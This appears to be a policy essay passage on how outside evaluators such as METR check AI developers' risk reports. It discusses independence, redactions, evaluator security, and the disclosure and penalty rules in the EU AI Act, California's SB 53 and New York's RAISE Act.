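An earlier review shows that outside readers can also catch ordinary mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no" in its February risk report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Readers who saw only METR's agreement could have mistaken it for approval of Anthropic's reasoning.

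Evaluators should also state whether they reviewed the redactions. For a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR (2025) judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that the company had marked them accurately. The updated version of METR's May review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the private evidence METR used, but METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

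### How independent is the evaluator?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

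The criticism of METR's authority is correct, but the criticism of its independence is harder to assess. METR has repeatedly published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, and if companies can veto reviews, the public may see only the ones that companies can tolerate. Letting companies redact trade secrets, and letting the evaluator disclose that redactions took place, is much safer than a veto.

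Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and stated that except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Working with competing companies makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, but each company still decides whether to take part.

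### Who takes the editor's part?

Medical checklists did little when nobody compared them with the paper, but authors submitting to BMJ Open responded when an expert listed what was missing and an editor backed the request for it. Checking a model report would require someone who receives the document, knows what it should contain, and can make the company respond. The table shows who could do this as of December 2026.

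| Route | What developers must report | To whom | Does anyone check completeness? | Penalty for gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Whatever they have promised | The public or a chosen evaluator | Only if an outsider decides to or the company invites one | Bad publicity |
| Government institutes | What their agreement covers | The institute | The institute can, within the agreement | None beyond the agreement |
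| Purchasers | What the contract requires | The buyer | The buyer can | A lost sale or a contract claim |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A model report on severe risks, tests and safeguards | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | The AI Office can, but it does not approve releases | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The public, with some reports to the state's emergency services office | No routine check | Up to $1 million per violation |
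| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Safety frameworks and similar summaries for new models | The public, with incident reports to the state | A new state office could | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

Voluntary promises are the weakest way to get withheld details checked, because the company chooses the standard, the evaluator and the consequences. But they can be faster than legislation. METR and SecureBio were reviewing private evidence while lawmakers were still deciding what to require.

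Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are well placed to handle hazardous details because they employ specialists and can use secret information about real threats. They could sign the attestations that STREAM calls for. However, they test private models largely through agreements with developers, so a company that dislikes their questions has some freedom to withdraw.

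Purchasers can put more direct pressure on a company because it wants their money. In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget instructed federal agencies to obtain basic documentation from suppliers of language models, including a model, system or data card. The memo concerned political neutrality rather than dangerous abilities, but agencies could ask for a completed STREAM template in the same way. But purchasers mainly want to know whether a product will work for them, and may care less about public safety.

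Only the legal routes carry substantial penalties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce severe risks. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a model report around the time of release. In it, they explain why they consider the risks acceptable, describe their tests and safeguards, and include any available reports from outside evaluators. They also provide random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the tests, so they can't show only flattering ones.

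Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to demand further information, test models itself and impose fines, including for incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. The AI Office could therefore list the missing items and insist on an answer, though it can't refuse to publish. The public sees at most a summary of the report, so readers outside the AI Office would not know whether it had asked for more.

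Skilled staff may also be scarce. METR's home page lists the European AI Office among the bodies it assists. If regulators and companies rely on the same few experts, both could miss the same problems.

California's law requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders took part. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can sue. But it doesn't specifically require developers to report the number of questions, the elicitation method or the baseline, so a summary with little more detail than "the model scored 42%, below our threshold" might comply.

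SB 53 handles redactions better. A developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could compare the published and unredacted versions, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The main addition is an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. If its staff compared every report with a list of required facts, they would do a job similar to a journal editor's, but the law does not require developers to pass such a check before releasing a model.

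The penalties also differ greatly in size. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million in the EU. In California, it would have to commit hundreds of violations to risk fines totaling that much.

### Cost, secrecy and legal exposure

Developers can object that outside checks take too much time. METR's November assessment took about 28 person-weeks, plus the time of the Anthropic staff who answered questions. Checking whether a report contains the facts needed to interpret its results would take much less time, because most of those facts are in the testers' own records. Companies could reserve long investigations for the few claims that a release decision depends on. The shortage of qualified evaluators limits outside checks more than money does, at least for the largest companies.

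A stronger objection is that every additional person who sees a dangerous detail could leak it, and evaluators are attractive targets for hackers. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key to public AI models in March, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

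Evaluators can reduce the risk by limiting who knows each detail. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Evaluators can also work on the company's own computers and take no copies away. These measures don't remove the risk, so companies should show evaluators hazardous details only when a conclusion depends on them.

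Commercial secrecy deserves less deference. Cotra notes that companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because competition and the law make it hard to share them privately. A redaction that protects a company's lead can therefore also stop a rival from adopting a better safeguard. These two effects can be hard to separate, which is a reason to let an outsider judge each redaction.

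Companies may also fear that an honest report will become evidence in a lawsuit. SB 53 gives them some protection because its ban on misleading statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Concealment carries a legal risk too, because a court may order a company to produce the private version of a report whose public version sounded more confident.

Fear of liability could lead a company to avoid looking for dangers. METR acknowledges this problem in a proposal for more disclosure, according to a summary by PulseAugur. A rule that covers only known risks would reward companies for not looking. The EU's AI Act is better in this respect because it requires developers of the most capable models to test for severe risks as well as report what they find.
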